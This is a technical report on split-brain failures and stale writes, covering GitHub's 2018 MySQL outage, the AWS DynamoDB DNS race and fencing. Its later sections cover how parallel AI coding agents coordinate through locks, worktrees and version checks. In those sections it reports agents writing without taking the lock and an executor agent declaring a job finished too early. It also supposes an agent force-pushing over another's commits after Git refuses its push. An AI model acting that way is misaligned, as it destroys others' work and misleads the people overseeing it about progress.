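GitHub stored issues, pull requests and user accounts in clusters of MySQL database servers. In each cluster, one server, the primary, accepted writes, and the others, its replicas, copied them shortly afterwards. A program named Orchestrator promoted a replica to primary whenever a primary failed. Copies of Orchestrator ran at several sites and elected a leader by majority vote.

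According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), maintenance work on optical equipment cut off the main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds, starting at 22:52 UTC on 21 October. GitHub's failovers usually took 10 to 13 seconds, so Orchestrator, its failover software, had time to act. Copies of Orchestrator on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast formed a majority and began promoting West Coast servers to primary. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications immediately sent their writes to those servers.

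During the break, the old primaries in the East had also accepted writes that had not reached the West, so each coast now held writes that the other lacked. One of the busiest clusters had 954 unreplicated writes in the East.

*Un-split brain MySQL via gh-mysql-rewind* (2019), a post from GitHub's database engineers, explains why the two sets could not simply be merged. MySQL numbers new rows automatically. If the last issue before the break was row 5000, servers on both coasts would number their next issue 5001, and comments on either issue would refer to that number. Many tables also forbid duplicate values, so a server replaying the other side's changes would reject some of them. A replica can only follow a primary whose history it shares.

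GitHub kept the West Coast writes, which by then covered more than 30 minutes, and saved the few seconds of East Coast writes from the database logs to reconcile later. But its applications in the East ran too slowly when each database call had to cross the country, so the primaries had to return to the East. Engineers first had to rebuild the servers there from backups of up to several terabytes.

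| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October, 22:52 | The connection fails for 43 seconds, and Orchestrator starts the failover |
| 23:19 | Engineers pause website builds and notifications to other services (webhooks) to protect data |
| 22 October, 06:51 | Several rebuilt clusters in the East are copying newer data from the West |
| 11:12 | All primaries are back in the East, but dozens of replicas are hours behind |
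| 16:24 | The replicas have caught up, and GitHub restores its original arrangement |
| 23:03 | GitHub finishes a backlog of over 5 million webhook events and 80,000 builds |

The disruption lasted 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break. GitHub reported that it lost no user data, although it was still reconciling writes by hand when it published its analysis on 30 October. It also dropped about 200,000 webhook messages that had expired in the queue.

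### Why a majority vote did not stop the old primaries

*Split brain* is a condition in which two parties both act as the sole authorised writer. A majority vote prevents two candidates from winning the same election, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one voter and each voter supports only one candidate per round. An isolated minority cannot elect a leader, and an existing leader in that minority steps down. This safeguard worked at GitHub, where the Orchestrator leader in the isolated data centre lost its position.

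The vote only settled which copy of Orchestrator could order a failover, and the MySQL primaries took no part in it. In June 2018, four months before the outage, GitHub (2018) had explained that each copy of Orchestrator recorded a change of primary in a directory in its own data centre, and that proxies there then redirected writes to the new primary. News of the change could not reach an isolated data centre, so its proxies kept sending writes from local applications to the old primary.

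MySQL's safeguard against losing writes did not stop the old primary either. GitHub's primaries waited for a replica to confirm each write, but those replicas were in the same data centre, so an isolated primary could still reach them. If no replica answered within 500 milliseconds, the primary carried on without confirmation. This configuration protects against the crash of a single server and keeps the site available, but it allows two primaries to operate during a network break.

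GitHub had already listed this exact case as unhandled in its June description, and said work was under way on shutting down the old primary from inside the isolated data centre. It also judged the operational cost of avoiding split brain altogether to be "very high".

One way to prevent conflicting writes is to require a majority of servers for every write, as well as for the choice of leader. An old primary that cannot reach a majority then cannot commit anything. Uber's *Improving MySQL Cluster Uptime Part 2* describes MySQL groups of three servers in which a cut-off minority leaves the group after one second. However, requiring a majority makes each write wait for another server. If the servers are on different coasts, that wait adds the same delay that GitHub's applications couldn't tolerate.

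After the outage, GitHub decided to stop Orchestrator from promoting primaries across regions. This prevents the kind of failover that led to the conflicting writes, but if a whole region fails, its clusters have no writer until an engineer intervenes or another mechanism takes over.

### Cutting off the old writer

The other way is to stop the old writer physically. ClusterLabs' *Fencing*, part of the documentation for the cluster manager Pacemaker, defines fencing as making a machine unable to run its services even if it ignores commands. The usual method, called STONITH ("Shoot The Other Node In The Head"), is to cut the machine's power. Another method, fabric fencing, leaves the machine running but cuts its access to the network or the shared disk. Unlike a fencing token, neither method requires the protected resource to check anything.

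Such force is necessary because an unresponsive machine may still be running. ClusterLabs' *Why Is Fencing Necessary?* explains that if the cluster then starts a second copy of a database, the two copies can corrupt the data or end up with different data.

The order of the steps therefore matters. The Lustre Wiki's *Lustre Server Fault Isolation with Pacemaker Node Fencing* describes a procedure in which the healthy machines form a majority, fence the faulty one, and only then take over its services. GitHub's failover skipped the fencing step.

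A fence must also work when the machine it targets is unresponsive. For this reason, Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* rules out methods that log in to the machine and ask it to shut down. It also warns about power controllers that share a power supply or network connection with their host. If one failure disables both, the cluster cannot confirm that the old writer has stopped, so it has to stop all its services. At GitHub, a fence operated from the West Coast would have had this problem because the broken link would also have blocked the shutdown command, which explains the plan for a fence inside the isolated data centre. Such a fence has to detect the isolation and finish its work before the other side promotes a new primary.

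### The limits of leader election in Kubernetes

Kubernetes relies on timing of this kind. It runs spare copies of its control programs, which compete for a lease that makes one of them the leader. By default, a leader that cannot renew its lease gives up after 10 seconds, while the others wait 15 seconds before they take over. The ratio between the two periods allows for one clock running roughly 1.5 times as fast as another, but not for a leader that freezes and later resumes.

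The documentation of the library that performs these elections, Kubernetes' *leaderelection* (2024), warns that the library "does not guarantee that only one client is acting as a leader" and names fencing as the missing property. The source code, Kubernetes' *leaderelection.go* (2015), shows why. The library reads and updates one shared record, which holds the leader's name, the time of the last renewal and a counter that rises whenever leadership passes to a new holder. It controls only who may write to that record. The counter could in principle serve as a fencing token, but the library does not attach it to the leader's other writes.

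Kubernetes reduces the risk of conflicting writers by requiring a control program to exit as soon as it loses its leadership. *KEP-5366* (2025), a design proposal, explains this rule. From version 1.37, one of the main control programs also releases its lease when it shuts down, so a successor need not wait for the lease to expire. It may release the lease only after all its internal tasks have finished. The proposal describes a small risk that two leaders will run briefly if the program releases the lease too early.

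### AWS: an old plan replaces a new one

Even perfect fencing would not have prevented the AWS outage, because the worker that caused it had a valid lock. The failure began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two kinds of program kept the DNS entries current. A Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic and what share each should get. Three identical Enactors in separate facilities applied these plans through Route 53, the AWS service that stores DNS entries.

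Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, described the lock in a talk, which Kazuya published as an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each endpoint (a DNS name through which customers reach the service) had its own lock, a text record with the holder's name and an expiry time. Every batch of changes began by deleting this record, which had to match exactly what the Enactor expected, and creating it again. Route 53 applies either a whole batch or none of it, so if another Enactor had taken the lock, the deletion failed and nothing changed. A paused Enactor therefore could not write after losing its lock.

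The system did less to guard against outdated plans. An Enactor compared its plan with the installed one only once, before it started working through the endpoints. On the night of 19 October 2025, one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row, waited longer between attempts, and fell far behind. The table shows the sequence of events. Its plan numbers are made up and come from Howard's talk, except for 109, which this report adds for the plan installed at the start.

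| Step | Delayed Enactor | Fast Enactor | Main endpoint uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | confirms that plan 110 is newer than the installed plan | | plan 109 |
| 2 | waits for the lock while the Planner writes many more plans | | newer plans in turn |
| 3 | | applies plan 145 to every endpoint | plan 145 |
| 4 | | starts deleting plans much older than 145 | plan 145 |
| 5 | gets the lock and applies plan 110 | | plan 110 |
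| 6 | | deletes plan 110 | nothing |

After step 6, DNS returned no addresses for DynamoDB's main endpoint in AWS's Northern Virginia region, so no program could open a new connection through it.

The next Enactor should have repaired this by installing a newer plan. But each update also had to save the plan it was replacing so that operators could roll back to it, and the active plan had been deleted, so there was nothing to save. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard explains that the code could not handle this case, so every later update failed until engineers intervened.

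### Where a check would have stopped the old plan

The freshness check in step 1 was correct when the Enactor made it. By step 5 it was a stale read. The write should have included the condition

point the endpoint to plan 110 only if the installed plan is older than 110

with the comparison and the change in one indivisible step. The installed plan was 145, so Route 53 would have left it in place.

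The method behind the lock could also have kept the delayed Enactor from replacing a newer plan with an older one. If each endpoint had a second text record with the number of its installed plan, the delayed Enactor's batch would have tried to delete the record "109" and create "110". By step 5 the record would have contained "145", so the deletion and the rest of the batch would have failed. This version check would still let an operator return to an older plan on purpose, since the operator's request would correctly name 145 as the plan to replace.

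Such a check can still fail if the worker retries carelessly. The Enactors were built to retry until they had applied their plan everywhere. If the delayed Enactor had responded to the refusal by changing the expected value from "109" to "145" and trying again, it would still have installed plan 110. After a refusal, a worker must repeat the decision that depended on the old value, which in this case is whether its plan is newer than the installed one.

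A check at step 6 would have limited the damage. If the clean-up had deleted only plans that no endpoint was using, DynamoDB would have run on the old plan until an Enactor installed the next one. Customers might have reached machines that were no longer the best choice, but the entry would not have been empty.

Comparing plans once was probably harmless for years because delays were short. Howard said that the team had considered an Enactor installing a slightly old plan, but never one so old that the clean-up would delete it immediately. When engineers later built a formal model of the system, they found that the original design was free of the race and that small changes to the code had introduced it. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) concludes that a model built at design time would not have caught the bug. The blog also points out that the redundant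 Enactors, the lock, the clean-up and the rollback feature all existed to make the service more reliable. The engineers used AI only afterwards, when Amazon's assistant Q helped them search logs and compare the model with the code.

DynamoDB's errors lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time to 2:40 a.m., almost three hours. Engineers had identified the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the DNS entries by 2:25 a.m. Problems in dependent services extended the whole event to about 14 and a half hours. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and by 28 October had a fix running in every region.

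Kubernetes has the same weakness. Even a sole leader may decide on old information, because Kubernetes control programs work from a local copy of the cluster's state, which can lag behind. With version 1.36, Kubernetes (2026) introduced a function that reports the latest version of the state this copy has received. A program can use it to detect that its copy is out of date, but the program can still be delayed between that check and its write, as the Enactor was.

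### Two schedulers that both assign work to agents

Suppose a scheduler (agent developers often call it an orchestrator) gives work item W-311 to agent A, then loses contact with its standby copies. The standbys elect one of themselves as the new scheduler, which gives W-311 to agent B. As at GitHub, the election produces one legitimate leader but doesn't stop the old one. The old scheduler may keep assigning tasks, and agent A keeps working on W-311.

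The new scheduler also has to cut off the agents that the old one started, because A already has its instructions and could keep acting on them after the old scheduler stops. Pacemaker's two methods have close equivalents here, though this is only an analogy because its documentation concerns machines. Stopping the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs, corresponds to cutting the power. Revoking its credentials corresponds to fabric fencing, because the agent can still generate text and edit its private files but can no longer write to the repository or cluster.

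Revoking A's credentials preserves its work, so if the scheduler was wrong to give up on A, somebody can still inspect the unfinished change and perhaps use it. Stopping A's sandbox may instead discard many minutes of paid inference. Revocation works as a fence only if each agent has its own credentials, since revoking shared ones would also stop B. The agent must also have no other way in, such as a second key stored in its environment. A message telling A to stop can't replace either method because, like the login-based devices that Red Hat rejects, it works only if the recipient receives it and complies.

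The new scheduler should likewise cut A off and confirm that A is cut off before giving W-311 to B. If it can't confirm this, it must either leave the task idle or risk two writers, unless the repository itself checks epochs. GitHub's experience suggests that waiting is better when the data would be hard to reconcile.

The danger can last longer with agents than it did at GitHub. GitHub's applications switched to the new primaries as soon as the network recovered, so the period of double writing was short. Agent A still has its assignment, and unless something interrupts it, it may write an hour after a 43-second break.

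Duplicate work is also riskier with agents than with Enactors, because two agents with the same task will normally write different code, and applying both versions can break the program. Two Enactors applying the same plan produced identical DNS entries, so AWS could run three of them and use the lock mainly to keep the system easy to understand.

Changes that agents commit to separate Git branches are easier to reconcile than GitHub's databases were, and a reviewer can discard an entire branch. Agents that change a live database or a running cluster lack this advantage and may create the same kind of split history that GitHub faced.

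The AWS outage also shows that the fence itself could fail. AWS reported that its service for issuing temporary credentials had errors for almost an hour and a half that night. A scheduler that depended on the failing region to revoke an agent's access might have been unable to do so. Credentials that expire quickly avoid this problem because an isolated agent loses access automatically, but they also cut off healthy workers when renewal fails. During the outage, some machines in Redshift, AWS's data warehouse service, could not refresh their credentials. Automation tried to replace the machines, but new ones were unavailable, and AWS did not restore the last affected clusters until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

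Renewing many leases at once can be difficult too. AWS's system for managing physical servers held a lease on each one, and many of these leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB recovered, the system had so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the DNS repair.

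## Cursor and Anthropic let coding agents manage their own locks

At GitHub and AWS, ordinary programs held the elections and took the locks. In early 2026, Cursor and Anthropic described coding projects in which language models had to follow locking rules themselves. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had agents write a web browser. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had agents write a C compiler, which turns code in the C language into machine code.

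### Cursor's shared task file

Wilson Lin, a Cursor engineer, started the browser as a side project to see how much current models could do. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, he describes the first design for running many agents on it. All agents had equal rank and shared one file that showed what each was doing. Each agent read the file, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was supposed to keep two agents from claiming the same task.

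Twenty agents got only as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Lin's later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, gives the figure as one to three. Neither post explains how Cursor measured it.

The figure gives a rough idea of how long agents held the lock. Suppose that for each task an agent holds the lock for h minutes and works without it for w minutes. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the whole team finishes at most one task every h minutes, while an agent working alone finishes one every w + h minutes. The team is therefore worth at most

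(w + h) / h

agents. If that ratio is three, agents hold the lock for a third of their time, and if it is one, they hold it all the time. Updating a file takes milliseconds, so most of that time probably went into generating text with the lock in hand, or into locks that nobody had released. For twenty agents to work without queuing, each could hold the lock for at most a twentieth of its time, or 30 seconds of a ten-minute task.

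Agents also broke the locking rules. Some failed to release the lock or crashed while holding it. Others tried to acquire a lock they already held, or changed the file without taking the lock at all. Writing without the lock is the most dangerous error, because it can erase another agent's claim even if every other agent follows the rules. Lin writes that more prompting didn't help. Cursor also gave the agents a tool for waiting until another agent had finished, but they rarely used it. The posts give no counts for any of these errors.

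The models may well have known how locks work. In a test from *TraceFix* (2026), which has language models design coordination protocols, a model had to find a safe way for seven agents to share seven locks, and it produced a correct order for taking them on its first attempt. But a model can design a protocol in a single answer, whereas Cursor's agents had to keep track of a lock during long stretches of other work.

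### From version checks to planners and workers

Cursor next replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, which rejected an agent's write if the state had changed since the agent read it. Agents no longer had to wait for each other, and a crashed agent left no lock behind. Lin calls this simpler and more robust but gives no throughput figure for it.

The agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts of the browser, so the code kept changing without much progress. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy. Version checks only reject outdated claims, so they can't make an agent claim a difficult task. Cursor therefore stopped letting the agents that wrote the code choose their own tasks, and needed several attempts to find a design that worked.

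| Design | Who divided the work | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents with a lock | each agent | waiting and broken locking rules |
| Equal agents with a version check | each agent | no agent took on hard tasks |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | the planner, in advance | the slowest worker delayed the rest, and the plan couldn't adapt |
| Executor and workers | the executor, as work went on | the executor had too many duties, stopped starting agents and declared the job finished too early |
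| Planners, subplanners and workers | each planner, for its own part | some collisions and a steady rate of small errors, which Cursor accepted |

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand parts to subplanners, which can divide them further. Each worker receives one task and its own copy of the repository, has no contact with other workers, and sends back one report when done. Workers no longer need a lock or a shared file to find out what the others are doing.

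They still all pushed their changes to a shared main branch. Lin said in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, and that most commits had no merge conflict because the planners kept tasks apart. Cursor had first used an integrator, an agent that every change had to pass through, but hundreds of workers queued behind it. The integrator had the same effect as the original lock. After Cursor removed it, workers resolved their own conflicts.

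Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it at once and get in each other's way. Lin reports that tolerating small errors let agents keep working, and that other agents soon fixed the errors. The code then needs a final cleanup before release.

The posts can't show which of these changes helped. During the project, Cursor also switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and rewrote the instructions. A later run split the code into smaller packages.

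*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a later experiment that came closer to a controlled comparison. The old planner-and-worker system and a redesigned one each had to rebuild the database SQLite from its documentation, with the same models and time limit. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it, less than two hours into the run. In one file, 1,173 agents caused 7,771 conflicts. Planners had also duplicated each other's work, which left the code with three separate SQL packages. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

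Separating planners from workers was therefore not enough to achieve the "minimal conflicts" that Cursor had reported in January. The experiment doesn't show which part of the redesign helped, because Cursor changed much of the system at once and replaced Git with its own version control software. Conflicts also fell partly because the new system made fewer commits. The old system made 68,000 commits, with about one conflict per commit. The new one committed at about a seventieth of the old pace, which would give roughly 2,000 commits in four hours. If it had close to 1,000 conflicts, there was still about one for every two commits.

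### Lock files in Anthropic's compiler project

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents working without a planner. Each agent had its own copy of the repository. To claim a task, it created a text file named after the task, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, in a folder called `current_tasks`. When it finished, it merged the other agents' changes into its copy, pushed the result to the shared repository and deleted the file.

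If two agents claimed the same task at the same time, the first to push its claim to the shared Git repository got it. Git normally rejects a push if the shared branch contains commits that the sender doesn't have. This version check forced the second agent to fetch the first agent's claim before it could push its own, and it then picked a different task.

Carlini doesn't report the long waits that Cursor had. A likely reason is that each task had its own lock, whereas Cursor's agents all needed the same one. An agent could hold its lock for an hour and block only agents that wanted the same task, and those agents could pick another. But Carlini also used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which may have followed the locking rules better.

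The scheme still depended on the agents in other ways. Carlini describes nothing that would stop an agent from working on a task it hadn't claimed. The lock also covered only a file name, so two agents could claim the same bug under different names. Because the lock files had no expiry time, a crashed agent could leave its task claimed indefinitely. One agent accidentally killed its own process, although Carlini doesn't mention any abandoned locks.

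The scheme worked as long as there was plenty of separate work. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test from a large test suite, and later a different open-source program to compile. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, which was one giant task. All sixteen hit the same bug, wrote their own fixes, and overwrote each other's changes, so running that many agents didn't help. Git reports overlapping changes as a conflict, so the overwriting probably happened when agents resolved conflicts in favour of their own version.

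A stricter lock would have prevented the overwriting, but fifteen agents would then have had to wait while one fixed the bug. Carlini instead found a way to split the task, using GCC, an established C compiler:

1. A test program compiled a random selection of most Linux files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting system worked, the bug was not in the files compiled by the new compiler.
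3. If it failed, the program compiled some of those files with GCC as well, to narrow down the search.

Each agent could now look for different bugs in different files. Carlini later needed another method to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. This solution relied on having a finished compiler to compare against, which most software projects lack.

The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux, although it uses GCC for one step of booting it on ordinary PCs. Carlini calls the setup "a very early research prototype" and reports no comparison with a single agent or another way of claiming tasks.

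### Which faults software can fix

The two companies' accounts involve three faults that need different remedies.

| Fault | Example | Does it help if software enforces the lock? |
|---|---|---|
| The lock works, but others have to wait | Cursor's twenty agents | only if agents no longer hold the lock while generating text |
| Agents break the locking rules | writing without the lock, or never releasing it | yes, but locks left by crashed agents also need an expiry time and fencing |
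| The tasks are not independent | the Linux bug | no, someone has to divide the work differently |

Claude Code now has a feature called agent teams that moves part of the locking into software. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a lead agent creates a shared task list. The lead can assign tasks to teammates, or a teammate that has finished its work can claim the next free task. Claude Code locks the list's files while it records a claim, so the model doesn't have to manage the lock. The lock lasts only as long as the update. If an update takes 10 milliseconds and each task takes ten minutes, the formula above allows for 60,000 agents.

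However, the agents still have to report when they finish a task, and Anthropic warns that they sometimes don't. Any tasks that depend on the finished one then stay blocked, much as if an agent had forgotten to release a lock. Claiming a task also doesn't lock the files involved. The documentation warns that two teammates editing the same file will overwrite each other's work, and advises giving each teammate different files. Agent teams remain experimental and are off by default.

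Even a perfectly enforced lock doesn't guarantee progress. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle in which five agents sit in a circle and each needs the two forks beside it to eat. Software ensured that only one agent could hold each fork at a time. When all five agents acted at the same time, they deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in 13%. When the prompt told each agent which fork to take first, Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 runs. Prompting can therefore work for a short rule that depends only on an agent's position, even though it failed with Cursor's locks.

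Assigning files to agents in advance avoids the need for many locks, if the agents keep to their assignments. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, found that none of five agents edited a file they had been told to leave alone. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small. Even if the true violation rate were 40%, a test of five agents would find no violations about one time in thirteen.

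Muku also tested a case in which one agent renamed a data field that another agent's code relied on. With Claude Opus 4.8, the combined code worked in all 15 runs when a planner described the change to the second agent in advance, and in none when the agents had no coordination or only a vague warning. The planner's description was more precise than the warning, so timing alone may not explain the difference. Muku also specified by hand which files each task would touch, whereas Cursor's planners had to work this out themselves.

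How the work is divided can determine whether extra agents are worthwhile. In *When Parallelism Pays Off*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to divide the work on 28 software projects. On the larger projects, a system that divided the work file by file was 1.56 times as fast as working through the files in sequence, but cost 60% more. When the researchers grouped files that depended heavily on each other and gave each group to one agent, the work went 2.10 times as fast and cost 35% less. Claude Code's agent teams finished fastest, but produced worse code than the sequential version.

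A large team can also finish a project without being a good use of money. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents build whole programs and scored the results with tests that the agents couldn't see. Parallel helpers improved the average score by roughly 1 to 5 points, but made the runs 2.6 to 3.8 times as expensive. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well. The gain was larger on hard tasks, but a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent could get most of that gain when given one extra sentence of instructions, to examine the original program's behaviour before writing code.

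Neither company reports a comparison of this kind for the browser or the compiler. The closest is an informal one in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026), which describes how a developer with a single agent built a basic 20,000-line browser in three days. Cursor's browser had over a million lines and a wider scope, so the two projects are hard to compare.

Cursor has continued with central coordination. In September 2026, Lindh's *Introducing Projects* announced a product in which one coordinator can delegate work to thousands of agents. Most developers use similar designs more cautiously. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding-agent systems and found a coordinator with workers in seven. Those workers mostly searched the code in parallel and left the writing to a single agent, which avoids lost updates between them.

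## Separate worktrees or one shared workspace: the CAID and STORM experiments

Agents that write code at the same time can each work in a separate copy of the project and combine the results later, or they can share one set of files. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested separate copies with CAID, a system that uses Git worktrees. Two months later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, tested a shared workspace with STORM, a system that checks file versions before each write. Both papers used the same two benchmarks. On the benchmark made up of Python libraries, worktrees had a higher mean score than a single agent in the first paper but a lower one in the second.

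### What worktrees separate and what they share

Git stores a project as a chain of commits, each a snapshot of the files with a link to the commit before it. A branch is a name that points to the newest commit in a line of work. According to the Git (2025) worktree manual, each worktree has its own files, record of the current commit, and index, where Git prepares the next commit. Git also does not open the same branch in two worktrees unless the user forces it to.

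Worktrees of one repository share most of its Git data, including all branches and, by default, the configuration file. If one agent changes the author name in that file, the change applies to every agent. Worktrees also share the stash, where Git sets unfinished changes aside, so an agent that restores the latest entry may get another agent's work. An agent can also write outside its worktree, wherever its user account has write permission. Git doesn't isolate resources outside the repository, such as a test database that all the agents use.

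Git combines two branches with a three-way merge, which compares each branch with their last common commit. The common commit is necessary because a line that appears in only one branch could have been added there or deleted from the other.

The comparison works on lines of text. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (2023) explains that line-based tools report a conflict when two changes affect the same or consecutive lines. If even one unchanged line separates them, the changes merge without a reported conflict, even when they are incompatible. Line-based tools can also report a conflict between compatible changes. In an example from Git's guide to advanced merging, a merge stops because one branch had changed the whitespace in a file.

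### A clean merge that breaks the program

The rename conflict that Yang, Li and colleagues describe can occur even if the renaming agent looks for callers first. Suppose agent A renames the function `parse_config` to `load_config`, searches for callers, and updates the one it finds in `main.py`. Agent B starts from the same commit and adds a call to `parse_config` in `report.py`.

| File | Common commit | A's branch | B's branch | After the merge |
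|---|---|---|---|---|
| `utils.py` | defines `parse_config` | defines `load_config` | unchanged | defines `load_config` |
| `main.py` | calls `parse_config` | calls `load_config` | unchanged | calls `load_config` |
| `report.py` | no call | unchanged | calls `parse_config` | calls `parse_config` |

No file changed on both branches, so Git reports no conflict. The merged program still calls a function that no longer exists, even though both branches may have passed all their tests.

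In a compiled language, the compiler would find the missing function. Towqir, He and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Build Conflicts via Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations*, call this a build conflict and note that several tools detect such conflicts but few help resolve them. Python reports the error only when it runs the import or the call, so the fault may stay hidden until someone asks for a report. Agents therefore have to rerun the tests after merging, and those tests have to execute the new call.

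### Refused pushes and forced pushes

Agents that work in separate repositories publish their commits by pushing them to a shared server. Suppose A and B both start from commit X and A pushes first. Git rejects B's push until B merges A's commit, as in Anthropic's compiler project, because the push would otherwise drop A's commit from the branch's history. An update that keeps all earlier commits is called a fast-forward.

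This version check covers the whole branch, so B has to merge even if A changed an unrelated file. It guarantees that A's commit stays in the history, but B can still discard A's text when resolving conflicts.

Pushing with `--force` skips the check. If B does this, the branch moves to B's commit, everyone builds on that, and a later cleanup may delete A's commit from the server. An agent that treats the refusal as an obstacle may well try a forced push.

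The option `--force-with-lease` is safer. It replaces the branch only if the server's copy still points to the commit the user expects. Despite its name, it is a version check, since nothing expires. Unless the user names the expected commit, Git takes it from a local record of the server's branch, and every fetch updates that record. The Git manual for pushing warns that a background fetch, for example by an editor, defeats the protection. Worktrees add another way for this to happen, because they share the local record:

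| Step | Event | Main branch on the server | Shared local record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B start work in two worktrees of one repository | X | X |
| 2 | A colleague pushes commit D | D | X |
| 3 | B runs a fetch | D | D |
| 4 | A, which has never seen D, pushes with `--force-with-lease` | A's commit | A's commit |

At step 4 the server's branch matches the record, so Git accepts the push and D disappears from the branch. If A had named X as the expected commit, Git would have refused the push. Administrators can also configure the server to reject every push that would discard commits, even a forced one.

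### CAID: a manager and separate worktrees

CAID stands for Centralized Asynchronous Isolated Delegation. One agent acts as manager and others as engineers:

1. The manager works out which parts of the project depend on which others. A task becomes available once everything it depends on is in the main branch.
2. The manager assigns available tasks and gives closely connected files to the same engineer.
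3. Each engineer works in its own worktree, runs the relevant tests and commits the result.
4. The manager tries to merge the commit into the main branch. If there is a conflict, the engineer that made the commit fetches the latest main branch, resolves the conflict and submits again.
5. The manager updates its list of dependencies and assigns the next task.

Geng and Neubig tested CAID on two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents fill in the function bodies removed from 16 Python libraries, and the score is the share of tests that pass, averaged across libraries. In PaperBench, agents write the code for 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a language model grades it against a checklist.

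Geng and Neubig also tested a shared workspace. The manager assigned separate files and told engineers not to interfere with each other, but no software enforced this. All three arrangements in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Arrangement | Commit0-Lite | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.1 | 57.2 |
| Shared workspace with instructions | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Separate worktrees | 59.1 | 63.3 |

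Geng and Neubig attribute the different results for instructions to differences between the tasks. Commit0-Lite provides a file structure that the manager can divide, whereas in PaperBench the manager has to plan the structure from the paper.

The advantage of worktrees over a single agent was statistically significant on both benchmarks (p = 0.006 and p = 0.046). Their advantage over instructions is less certain. If scores in this second comparison vary from task to task about as much as in the first, the 3-point difference on Commit0-Lite is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance, and the 7.8-point difference on PaperBench is about 2.3 standard errors. The evidence that separate directories help, beyond the effect of using more agents, therefore comes mainly from PaperBench.

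On Commit0-Lite, CAID's teams averaged 313 steps per library, compared with 85 for the single agent. They cost over four times as much and took more than twice as long, partly because merging and testing happened one commit at a time. Raising the single agent's limit from 100 to 200 steps barely changed its score, so extra steps alone probably don't explain CAID's gain. The improvements of 14.7 and 25.6 points in the paper's abstract come from the model MiniMax 2.5, while Claude gained about 6 points on each benchmark.

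### STORM: one workspace with a check on every write

In STORM (State-Oriented Management), all engineers work on the same files. A manager again assigns a separate set of files to each, but engineers can read and edit others when necessary. The check works as follows:

1. Every file has a version number, which starts at 1 and rises by one with each accepted write.
2. When an engineer reads a file through the editing tool, STORM returns the text with its version number and adds both to the engineer's read set.
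3. When the engineer tries to write, STORM compares the entire read set with the current files. The write is valid only if

   version read = current version, for every file in the read set

4. STORM applies a valid write in one indivisible step.
5. Otherwise it rejects the write. The engineer receives the current text of the file it wanted to change, a list of what changed there since it last read it, and the old and new version numbers of any other outdated files.
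6. The rejected engineer also gets a short reservation on the file it wanted to change, so that two engineers don't keep invalidating each other's writes.

Liu and colleagues base this on Kung and Robinson's optimistic concurrency control. A rejected engineer keeps its context and learns what has changed, so it doesn't start from scratch. The reservation reduces the risk of starvation but covers only one file, so the retry can still fail if another engineer changes a different file in the read set.

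STORM would prevent some versions of the rename failure. Suppose B reads `utils.py` at version 12, and A's rename raises it to 13. When B tries to add the old function name to `report.py`, STORM rejects the write, even though nobody else has touched `report.py`. B reads `utils.py` again and uses the new name.

If B writes first, the result depends on what A has read. If A opened `report.py` while looking for callers, A's copy is now out of date, so STORM rejects the rename. If A never opened that file, or B created it after A's search, STORM accepts the rename and the program breaks just as it did after the Git merge. Searching from the shell wouldn't help, because STORM records only what agents read through its editing tool.

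STORM also checks each write separately, while Kung and Robinson's method validates a whole task before publishing any of it. A's rename needs one write to `utils.py` and another to `main.py`. Between the two writes, other engineers see a broken program, and if STORM rejects the second write, the first stays in place.

Because the check covers whole files, it also rejects harmless changes. If two engineers edit different functions in the same file, their edits still conflict, and a file that everyone needs can become a bottleneck. The version check doesn't show why an engineer made a change, so STORM also requires engineers to put a short comment above each edit with their name and the edit's purpose.

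### STORM's results

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four engineers, STORM scored far higher than the alternatives on Commit0-Lite. The second score column pools all tests, so libraries with thousands of tests dominate it. The cost and time totals are calculated from the paper's per-point figures.

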